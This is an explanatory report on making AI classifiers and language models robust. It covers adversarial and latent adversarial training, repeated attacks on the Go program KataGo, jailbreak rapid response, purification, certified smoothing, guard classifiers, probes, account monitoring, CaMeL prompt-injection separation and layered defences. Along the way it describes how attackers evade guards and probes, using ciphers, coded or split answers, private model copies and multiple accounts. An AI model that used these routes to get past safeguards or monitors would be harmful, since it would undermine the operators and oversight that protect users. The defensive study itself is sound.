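On ImageNet-100, the perceptually trained model classified 32.5% of pictures correctly when the attacker could choose among L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks. L2 training gave 12.3% and L-infinity training 0.5%. The perceptual model had not trained on any of the five attacks, but its perceptual budget nearly contains several of them. The result is therefore better evidence that training on a wider range of attacks helps than that the protection extends beyond that range. A conspicuous sticker on an object falls outside the budget. Even within the budget, the full-strength perceptual attack cut the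 most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy.

### Attacking the model's internal activations

Text has no equivalent of LPIPS that developers agree on, but a language model does have internal activations, and a developer can attack those directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this approach to protect against failures without having examples of the inputs that cause them. If h is the part of the network up to a chosen layer and g is the rest, the training objective is

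min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

The developer runs an ordinary input up to the chosen layer, searches for the small change δ to the activations that does the most harm, and passes the altered activations through the remaining layers. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the right answer. Many different prompts may cause a failure by pushing the model into similar internal states. If so, training on those states could cover prompts that nobody has thought of.

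Casper and colleagues used latent adversarial training to defend against attack types left out of training and to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants during training and later sets off with a particular trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a successor, targeted latent adversarial training, which steers the disturbance towards a specific harmful behaviour. Both versions avoid the slow search for working jailbreaks.

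*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the disturbed examples in these methods show a narrow range of behaviour, while real jailbreaks produce many kinds of harmful answers. It proposes searching for varied harmful answers to plain harmful requests, without targeting a set answer, and reports better robustness with no loss of usefulness. A more basic difficulty is choosing the budget, because people can judge whether a change to a photograph is small but can't do the same for a list of activations. The search may find activations that no prompt could produce and miss some that a prompt could.

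### The worst of 180 attacks

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested training-based defences by running nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths, against 16 CIFAR-10 models. Like Kang and colleagues, they scored a model's accuracy as a percentage of what training on the same attack achieves, using a ResNet-18 for that baseline. A model's worst-case score is the lowest of its 180 results.

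The best worst-case score was 3.30. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) later repeated this as "3.3% robustness", which is easy to mistake for accuracy. The score is a percentage of the accuracy that training on the attack itself would give, so if that accuracy were 60%, a score of 3.30 would mean about 2% accuracy. Since no model can exceed 100% accuracy, the best model's accuracy under its worst attack was at most 3.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten classes.

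That model combined perceptual training with the variation penalty that Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed in 2022. Perceptual training without the penalty scored 3.04. Both models classified only about 72% of unaltered pictures correctly.

A model trained on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks with extra data had the highest average score, 67.76, but was not among the top three for worst-case score. In further experiments with perceptual training, more passes through the training data raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and extra data improved only the average. Choosing a model by its average score can therefore mean choosing one that is more vulnerable to the attack it handles worst.

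A newer test by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues used 12 attacks at fixed strengths and let the attacker choose the best one for each picture. A model trained only on L-infinity attacks classified 1.31% correctly. The best model trained on a single attack reached 8.36%, but it needed an added penalty for changes in its output under random noise. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 85.5% to 78.0%. The 8.36% is ordinary accuracy on a different set of attacks, so it is not evidence of an improvement on 3.30.

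### Planning to update the model

These results led Dai, Xiang and colleagues to argue that defenders should aim for resilience as well as robustness. Their definition sets four conditions:

- The model keeps its error low on attacks that were already known.
- When a new attack appears, the model has some resistance to it, though the allowed error is higher.
- Within a set time, an updated model brings the error on the new attack down to the level required for known ones.
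- The model stays accurate on unaltered inputs throughout.

The third condition is the main addition. A robustness test ends in failure when a new attack succeeds, but an operator still has a model in use and needs to know what to do next. In the full version of the problem, the defender sees only the altered inputs that attackers send. In an easier version, the defender also learns how each new attack works and can generate more examples of it.

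Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested the easier version by introducing four attacks to a CIFAR-10 model one at a time. The simplest update, training briefly on the newest attack alone, reduced the model's accuracy under earlier attacks. Accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.7% after initial training on them to 45.5% after an update for warping. The next update, for L-infinity attacks, cut accuracy under warping from 54.5% to 11.2%.

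To reduce forgetting, the developer can keep training on the old attacks, more often choosing those the model handles badly. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also added a penalty for how far an attack can move the model's output scores. They proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by the sum of the distances each attack can move those scores, plus an error term that shrinks with more data. Unlike the 2022 bound on variation, this one applies even if the new attack's set of changes doesn't contain the old one's.

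The table shows the model's accuracy with both remedies. The last column gives the hours each stage of training took.

| Latest attack added | L2 | Warping | L-infinity | Recolouring | Any of the four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (initial training) | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% | 17.2 |
| Warping | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% | 3.5 |
| L-infinity | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% | 2.9 |
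| Recolouring | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 |

The final model scores nearly as high as the 37.4% from worst-loss training on all four attacks, and took less than half the time to train. But it already had most of its protection before any update. Without the penalty, the initial L2 model scored only 1.2% when the attacker could use any of the four attacks.

In the first update, training against warping also more than halved the model's accuracy under L-infinity attacks, which the defender had not yet encountered. An attacker who discovered them next would have found the model easier to fool than before the update. On two other image datasets, training from scratch on all the attacks gave better results than updating.

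### Repeated repairs in Go

The longest record of a model being repaired and then attacked again comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any person. Earlier researchers had trained an opposing program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though it loses to human amateurs. The opposing program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo does not detect the danger, but a person who knows the trick can easily escape by capturing the small group first.

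In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from positions that showed the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents against later versions of KataGo. These opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The table gives their win rates, except for the May 2023 result, which comes from the earlier researchers.

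| KataGo version | Attacks already in its training | Newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | Ring attack: 97% |
| May 2023 | Original ring attack: mostly defeated | New ring attack: 47% |
| December 2023 | Original ring attack: 0% | New ring attack: 65%; gift attack: 91% |
| May 2024 | December's ring attack: 3%; gift attack: 0% | Newer ring attack: 75% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo considered 512 positions per move in the gift-attack games of December 2023 and May 2024, and 4,096 in the others. Even with 65,536 positions per move, the May 2024 version lost 56% of its games to the newest opponent, which took 9% as much computation to train as KataGo.

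Each repair worked against the attack it was meant for, but the repairs worked poorly against new versions of the ring attack, even though a person would hardly notice the difference between the versions.

The developer may have used too few examples or waited too long between rounds, so Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of their own, alternately training an opponent to beat the program and the program to beat that opponent. In each round of defence, the program played 18% of its games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. When searching 256 positions per move, it soon won more than 95% of games against each opponent it trained on, and it continued to beat the earlier ones.

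The opponent trained after the ninth round still won 59% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, and 42% when it examined 65,536. Another opponent, trained without access to the intermediate versions and with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. It won only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds did make some attacks harder. They also weakened the program's ordinary play enough that the June 2022 version beat the retrained one in 66% of games.

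Changing the network's design did not remove the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, and a ring attack beat it in 78% of games.

In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so a defender who learned of every attack immediately might keep up. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks could eventually make a Go program secure, and that faster ways of finding varied attacks would help. But Go should be an easy case for defenders, because the rules limit what an opponent can do and playing well against attackers need not conflict with playing well in general, so the result is strong evidence against assuming that a few rounds of retraining will fix all of a model's weaknesses.

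### How quickly a defender can respond

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defender of a language model can learn from one successful jailbreak. The study used six families of jailbreak, including requests in code and long conversations that gradually lead towards a forbidden subject. Given one successful example from each family, another language model wrote 1,000 imitations for different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues then retrained a guard classifier, which screened prompts, on these imitations and harmless prompts.

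Across three protected models, attack success fell by an average of 99.6% on new prompts from the same families and 93.6% on altered versions. For example, a guard that had seen requests in a Caesar cipher or in ASCII code was then tested on Morse code. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard trained only on copies of the original jailbreaks, and 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of imitations. The false refusal rate rose only slightly.

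A defender can therefore learn to block a family of jailbreaks from very few examples, which is much better than blocking one prompt at a time. But the altered versions were variants of attacks the defender had seen, and nobody designed them to beat the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how this defence works may find ways around it.

Repair also starts only when someone notices the attack. The experiment assumed that the operator could recognise harmful answers after sending them, and it did not measure how long this would take in practice. Each update to the image model took about three hours of training, but that training could start only once the developer knew how the attack worked. KataGo's developer added the two December attacks to its training in February 2024, and Tseng and colleagues confirmed the repair in the May version. Attackers can be faster.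 Peng and colleagues note that people publicly broke some leading language-model defences within hours of release.

The garden-centre chatbot's attacker gets 1,000 tries a day. Suppose a new jailbreak works 1% of the time and the tries are independent. The attacker then has an even chance of succeeding within 69 tries, which takes less than two hours if they spread the messages evenly over the day. If the repair takes a week, the attacker would succeed about 70 times before it arrives.

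Whether that repair is useful depends on what the attacker needs. A fraudster who needs 500 answers from the chatbot would need about 50 days to get them, so a repair within a week would prevent most of the harm. Someone who needs a single working step towards a weapon would probably have it on the first day, and no later update can undo that. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that attackers may first try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear. Operators who watch for minor failures could then repair the weakness before anyone uses it for something worse. They would get no warning if the attacker had a copy of the model and tested the jailbreak on that, as the garden-centre attacker can.

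## Choosing defences to put around the model

Retraining helps only after someone has noticed an attack. An operator can also put defences around the model that clean its inputs, check its answers or restrict what it can do. Some of these work against attacks that no one knew about in advance.

| Layer | What it reads | What it does | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purification | The picture | Adds noise and removes it again before classification | Small changes of many kinds | Attacks computed through the purifier; colour changes |
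| Randomised smoothing | Many noisy copies of the picture | Returns the most common answer | Every change within a calculated L2 distance | Anything beyond that distance, including most warping |
| Detector that abstains | The input | Rejects it or passes it to a person | Inputs unlike ordinary ones | Attacks made to look ordinary; false alarms |
| Guard classifier on prompts | The user's prompt | Blocks it | Recognisable harmful requests | Disguises that the model understands and the guard doesn't |
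| Guard classifier on answers | The model's answer | Blocks it or cuts it off | Harmful answers, however the user asked | Coded answers, or harm split into innocent-looking parts |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activations | Flags or blocks the exchange | Disguised requests that the model has understood | Prompts unlike its training data |
| Account monitoring and access limits | An account's history and its owner's identity | Slows, suspends or refuses the user | Repeated attempts | Many accounts, private copies of the model, slow follow-up |
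| Privilege separation | The source of each piece of data | Stops untrusted text from choosing actions | Instructions hidden in emails and web pages | Attackers who are themselves the user; false information |

### Cleaning the input

Purification tries to remove an attack from a picture before the classifier receives it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learned to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The method, DiffPure, needs no examples of attacks and doesn't change the classifier.

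1. Choose an amount of noise t\*, from 0 (none) to 1 (almost nothing but noise). A typical choice for CIFAR-10 is 0.1.
2. Mix the picture x with random noise z to get √α·x + √(1 − α)·z, where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* rises.
3. Run the diffusion model backwards from t\* to 0 in steps of 0.001, which makes 100 steps here. Each step removes some noise and adds a little fresh randomness.
4. Classify the result.

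With the usual settings for such a generator, α is about 0.90 when t\* is 0.1. The added noise then has a typical size of about 41 brightness steps, while an attack with a budget of 8/255 changes each value by at most 8. The noise obscures the attack, but a large shape such as a horse remains visible because it covers many pixels.

Nie and colleagues proved that attacked and ordinary pictures become statistically more alike as noise is added. They also proved a limit on how far the cleaned picture can be from the original, which grows with t\*, the setting that controls the amount of noise. There must be enough noise to remove the attack without erasing the object. The best t\* in their tests was 0.075 for L-infinity attacks, 0.1 for L2 attacks and 0.15 for warping, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have trouble choosing a value.

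In the first tests of DiffPure on unseen attacks, an ordinary ResNet-50 behind the purifier classified 70.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under L-infinity attacks, 70.9% under L2 and 55.0% under warping. With L-infinity adversarial training and no purifier, the same network classified only 4.8% correctly under warping.

Those figures depended on how well the testers could attack the purifier. A white-box attacker needs the gradient through all of the purifier's 100 steps, and storing every step takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this by solving a second equation that estimates the gradient. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) instead computed the exact gradient by recalculating the steps as needed, averaged it over ten random runs, and ran the attack for 200 fairly large steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy under L-infinity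 attacks fell from 71.29% to 44.53%. Under L2 attacks it fell only from 80.60% to 75.59%, at the better of two noise settings.

The table shows Chen and colleagues' results on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. DiffPure's t\* is 0.1.

| Defence | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity adversarial training | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
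| DiffPure | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

Against warping, DiffPure still does better than adversarial training, but 12.89% is poor protection. This score came from a different classifier than the original 55.0%, so the stronger attack may not explain the whole difference.

Chen and colleagues noticed that the attacks never made the purifier produce a picture of a different class. Enough of the alteration survived cleaning to fool the classifier behind it. Their own defence, the last row of the table, therefore does without a separate classifier. It adds noise to the picture and has the diffusion model predict that noise ten times, each time on the assumption that the picture shows a different class. The probability of class y is proportional to

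exp(−average of w·‖predicted noise given y − actual noise‖²)

where w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The class with the smallest prediction error wins. Before this, the method moves each pixel value by up to 8/255 in whatever direction makes the picture more typical of real photographs. Without that extra step, robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks is only 35.94%.

The full method takes five such steps, but Chen and colleagues only had enough memory to run an exact attack on a one-step version. In that version, exact and approximate gradients gave nearly the same result (69.53% and 69.92%), which is reassuring. But DiffPure also looked strong until another team attacked it, so the 75.67% figure still needs to be tested by another team.

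A defender can also train the purifier. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) kept the classifier fixed and trained the purifier on adversarial examples, penalising it whenever the classifier misclassified the cleaned image. This raised one purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.73% to 59.18%. Another version scored 72.85%, just above the 70.64% Lin and colleagues quote for DiffPure, but that comparison uses DiffPure's original evaluation.

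Purification is slow. On one GPU, DiffPure increased the time to classify a CIFAR-10 image from 0.055 to 10.56 seconds, a factor of about 190. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use. They also considered it unable to defend against colour changes, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

### Guarantees from random noise

Adding noise can also give a guarantee that holds against any future attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter describe how to do this with randomised smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and returns the classifier's most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

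Suppose the most common answer, A, comes up with probability at least pA, and the runner-up, B, with probability at most pB. Then no change with an L2 size below R can alter the smoothed answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

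The formula comes from the attacker's best case. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and the attacker can move the cloud's centre. A's share falls fastest if the region where the classifier answers A ends at a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. After a move of length r, A's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two are equal when r = R. In the example, both reach 50% at a distance of 1.16.

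The defender has to estimate pA from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a guarantee was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the defender can conclude only that pA is above about 0.99993, which limits R to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. More noise allows a larger R but makes the pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, their method could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of pictures against changes with an L2 size of up to 0.5.

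The guarantee covers only changes measured by L2 distance. An L2 distance of 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ordinary colour picture, is less than one brightness step per value. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 can move the picture about ten times as far in L2 distance, and shifting a striped picture by one pixel can also exceed the guarantee. The formula guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius R, so if the smoothed classifier is wrong about the original picture, it will give the same wrong answer for every picture within R. For free text, there is no distance to compare with R.

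### Detecting attacks and declining to answer

It might seem easier to notice that something is wrong with a picture than to classify it correctly. Florian Tramèr argued in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that it is not much easier. Suppose a classifier with a detector labels an unaltered picture correctly, and for every change of up to ε it either gives the right label or rejects the picture. Tramèr showed how to turn it into a classifier that always answers and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

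1. Take the attacked picture, which lies within ε/2 of the original.
2. Search everything within ε/2 of the attacked picture for a picture that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of that picture.

The search always finds a picture, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 from the attacked picture, which is at most ε/2 from the original, so the picture found is within ε of the original. The detector accepts only correctly labelled pictures within that distance, so the label is right.

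The search would take impossibly long on real pictures, which is why the title includes "nearly", but the argument is still a useful check on surprising results. For example, a detector that works in this sense for 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 16/255 would imply that a classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, about 16 points above the best model on RobustBench. Tramèr applied the check to more than a dozen published detectors and found that most of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. It is more likely that nobody had attacked those detectors hard enough.

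The argument also works in reverse, so in principle a defender who may abstain can cover about twice the budget of one who must always answer. Abstaining is also useful in practice if the operator can handle the false alarms. Suppose the garden-centre chatbot receives 20 attacks and 20,000 harmless questions in a day, and a detector catches 90% of the attacks but also flags 0.5% of the harmless questions. It raises 118 alarms, and only 18 are real. The staff can read 150 referrals a day, so they can keep up, but a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 218 alarms and they would fall behind every day.

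### Guard classifiers on prompts and answers

For language models, the most familiar layer is a guard classifier. It scores each text for how likely it is to be harmful, and the operator blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions. Some operators prompt a general language model to act as the guard, while others train a classifier on labelled examples, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers.

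A guard on prompts can stop a request before the main model processes it. The guard's weakness is a variant of the mismatched generalisation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described. The guard is usually smaller than the model it protects, so the main model may be able to read a cipher or a rare language that the guard can't. The guard then lets through what looks like nonsense, and the main model answers it.

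A guard that checks the model's answers can block working steps towards a weapon however the user disguised the request. Attackers can respond by asking for the answer in code too, or by requesting it in pieces that look innocent separately. Timing is also a problem, because most chatbots display an answer as they write it. Checking only the finished answer makes every user wait, but checking it as it is written may block it after the useful part has appeared.

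Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so a guard can check that reasoning as well as the prompt and the answer. The reasoning may show plainly what a disguised request is for.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists building classifiers that reliably identify risks in real time as a main unsolved challenge. The detectors that did well on familiar attacks but worse on withheld ones illustrate the difficulty.

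### Activation probes

An activation probe uses the numbers, called activations, that the model computes internally while it processes a prompt or generates an answer. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the simplest probe calculates w·h + b and converts the result to a probability that the text is harmful. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate harmful from harmless examples. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds very little computation.

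A probe is appealing because a model must decode a disguised request to answer it. If the decoded meaning shows up in the activations, the probe can detect it even when neither the prompt nor a coded answer looks suspicious. The probe can also use what the protected model has learned, which a small guard lacks.

The probe's main known weakness, which Fomin measured, is that it performs worse on datasets left out of training. It is also a linear classifier, so many small shifts in the activations can add up to a large change in its score. An attacker who can download the model can compute its activations, train a similar probe and look for prompts that get past it. The garden-centre attacker can do this, but prompts that fool their probe may not fool the chain's probe.

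An operator who rents a model through another company's service usually can't see its activations. The garden-centre chain runs its own copy, so it can use a probe.

### Watching accounts and limiting access

All the layers so far examine one input or exchange at a time. Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across many of them, such as a user who sends forty versions of a refused request, or several new accounts that send nearly identical prompts. It can also connect questions that are harmless separately but part of a harmful plan.

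Suppose the garden-centre chain suspends any account after five flagged messages, and its guard flags 80% of attack attempts. An attacker then gets about six tries per account, or about 125 from 20 accounts, compared with 30,000 under the threat model. If each try has a 0.1% chance of working and the tries are independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success falls from near certainty to about 12%. A harmless customer who sends 50 messages, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a false flag, has about a 1 in 180,000 chance of being suspended. In practice, false flags cluster, so someone who asks about pesticides every week is at much greater risk.

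The benefit disappears if users can easily open new accounts. Access limits make this harder, for instance by requiring proof of identity or reserving the riskiest abilities for approved users. The chain would not want to ask every customer for a passport, but it could ask trade buyers of restricted chemicals to log in before the chatbot discusses those products in detail.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* classes monitoring as mainly a means of detection and escalation, because it lowers the risk only if it leads to a timely response, such as human review or restricted access. Like retraining, monitoring can come too late to stop an attacker who needs only one answer, and it can't detect attempts on a private copy of the model.

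### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The layers above are meant to stop the attacker from fooling the model. Another approach is to assume the attacker will succeed and limit the damage. This suits indirect prompt injection, where the operator can trust the user but not the documents the assistant reads.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a system of this kind, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and an attacker has added a line to the meeting notes.

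1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program: open the notes, find Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address and the name. It has no access to email or any other tool.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may see it.
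4. Before any action with outside effects, the software checks the labels against rules that the operator has written. If a rule forbids the action, the software stops or asks the user.

The planted line can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read that line. It might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The labels then show that the address came from the notes, so a rule can block a private document from being sent there without the user's approval.

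Training a model to be more robust makes successful attacks rarer, but some hidden instructions still work even on GPT-5.6 Sol, and an attacker can keep trying. CaMeL instead keeps commands and untrusted data apart. This separation doesn't rely on recognising attacks, so it holds against unseen attacks as well as known ones, even if every attack fools the quarantined model. Software engineers have long protected databases and web browsers the same way. Operators can also use CaMeL with existing models without retraining them.

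This design makes some tasks impossible. If a user says "do what my manager's email asks", the right actions depend on text that the privileged model may not read. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for assistants that use email, banking and similar tools, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone must also write and maintain the rules, and users who get too many requests for approval may start to approve everything.

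The guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, so an attacker can still plant a false figure in a report that then appears in the summary. Separation also does nothing against a jailbreak, because it treats the user's instructions as trusted. The garden-centre chain would need separation only if its chatbot were given new abilities, such as issuing refunds or reading suppliers' web pages. The case for separation is stronger for an assistant that handles private email, because nobody can undo a leak.

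### What developers use now

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026 by a research centre on AI governance, groups developers' current safeguards into five practices. Two change the model itself: filtering dangerous material out of its initial training data, and training it further, which includes teaching it to refuse. Monitoring and access control apply once people are using the model. The fifth practice, evaluation before release, informs whether to release a model and which safeguards to choose. Guard classifiers and probes fit most naturally under monitoring. Purification and randomised smoothing are not among the five, which makes sense when attackers can type whatever they like.

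Developers give similar accounts. In its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, includes classifiers and user monitoring among the measures its members use or study. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, names four layers: training the model to behave well, running it in isolated computing environments, safeguards that block harmful use, and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, after an incident in July showed that isolation alone could not contain the most capable ones.

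Such lists don't show how well a developer has built each layer. Twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but outsiders struggle to verify them, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). The update it summarises, from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

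Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured how much developers differ. In July 2026 they tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 guided by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided |
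|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Finding a successful attack by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers screen prompts, reasoning and answers, using either the text or the activations, and note that other developers already use such methods in their products. The comparison can't show which layer made the difference, since the models also differ in their training. The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because the test left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. All four developers serve the same public, so an attacker who fails against one model can try another.

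## How much protection a combination of defences gives

Operators usually arrange their layers as a veto stack, in which any one layer can block an input or an answer. An attack then succeeds only if every layer misses it. A prompt that gets past a guard on prompts may still produce an answthat a guard on answers blocks. The attacker can ask for a coded answer to evade the second guard, but that request may look suspicious to the first. When layers have different weaknesses, the attacker has to find one prompt that gets past all the layers.

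Combining defences can greatly increase protection. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. They were writing about ways to make AI systems behave well, but the arithmetic also applies to filters.

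Some experiments support layering too. Luo and Han (2026) studied 19 attacks and 15 defences in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. No single defence was best against every attack, but well-chosen combinations greatly reduced attack success with little loss of usefulness. The attackers sent single prompts and saw only the model's text output.

How close a stack comes to Dung and Mai's best case depends on co-failure, which means two layers failing on the same input.

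### When miss rates multiply

Suppose we test two layers on the same attacks. Let b₁ be 1 when the first layer misses an attack and 0 when the layer catches it, and define b₂ the same way for the second layer. The miss rates p₁ and p₂ are the averages of b₁ and b₂. The product b₁b₂ is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. By the definition of covariance, this rate equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of b₁ and b₂.

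The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. Together the layers miss 1% of attacks if they are independent, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.5, the second layer still catches 45% of the attacks that the first misses, compared with 90% when the layers are independent. If ρ were about −0.11, the joint miss rate would be zero, because each layer would catch everything the other missed.

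If two layers have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses can't reach 1. If one misses 1% of attacks and the other 20%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.20. At that correlation, the weaker layer misses every attack that the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection even though the correlation looks low.

False alarms also accumulate across layers, because a harmless question gets an answer only if every layer allows it. If five layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless questions and their mistakes are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. For the garden-centre chatbot, this means blocking about 980 of its 20,000 harmless questions a day, but its threat model allows fewer than 100. If all five layers blocked the same harmless questions, the total would stay at 1%. An operator therefore wants layers that miss different attacks but wrongly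 block the same harmless questions.

### Why separate defences fail together

Layers can be correlated even if none of them influences another. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explained this with a result from research on software reliability. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that layer A misses a particular attack x, and θ_B(x) the chance that layer B misses it. Suppose the two layers fail independently on any given attack. Across the whole range of attacks,

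joint miss rate = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where Q_A and Q_B are the layers' average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss.

Suppose 80% of attacks are easy and both layers stop all of them. Each layer misses half of the hard attacks, and a quarter of the hard attacks get past both. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks, and 5% get past both. An attacker who works out which attacks are hard will send only those, and 25% of them will get past both layers. A measured correlation between the layers' misses therefore holds only for the mix of attacks in the test.

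Software engineers had faced the same problem when protecting critical systems from programming errors. They had several teams write the same program separately, ran all the versions together and compared the results. This works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions do so in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases.

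Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed.

The students were told not to discuss the work, yet some made the same mistakes. Four assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. They cautioned that their result might not extend beyond the one small program they studied. Shared failures reduced the benefit of combining versions, but Littlewood and Strigini add that the combined systems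 in such experiments were still much more reliable on average than a single version.

An attacker can also look for inputs that defeat every layer. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three combinations of image defences. The first combined two ways of simplifying a picture that seem to cover each other's weaknesses. Reducing the number of colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The second combined a general classifier with specialists trained on smaller groups of classes. The third combined three detectors, designed separately by different researchers, and rejected an input if any of them flagged it.

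White-box attacks designed against the defences beat all three combinations with small changes to the images. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack needed an average L2 change of 0.11. With all three detectors in place, it needed 0.18, which is still too small for a person to see.

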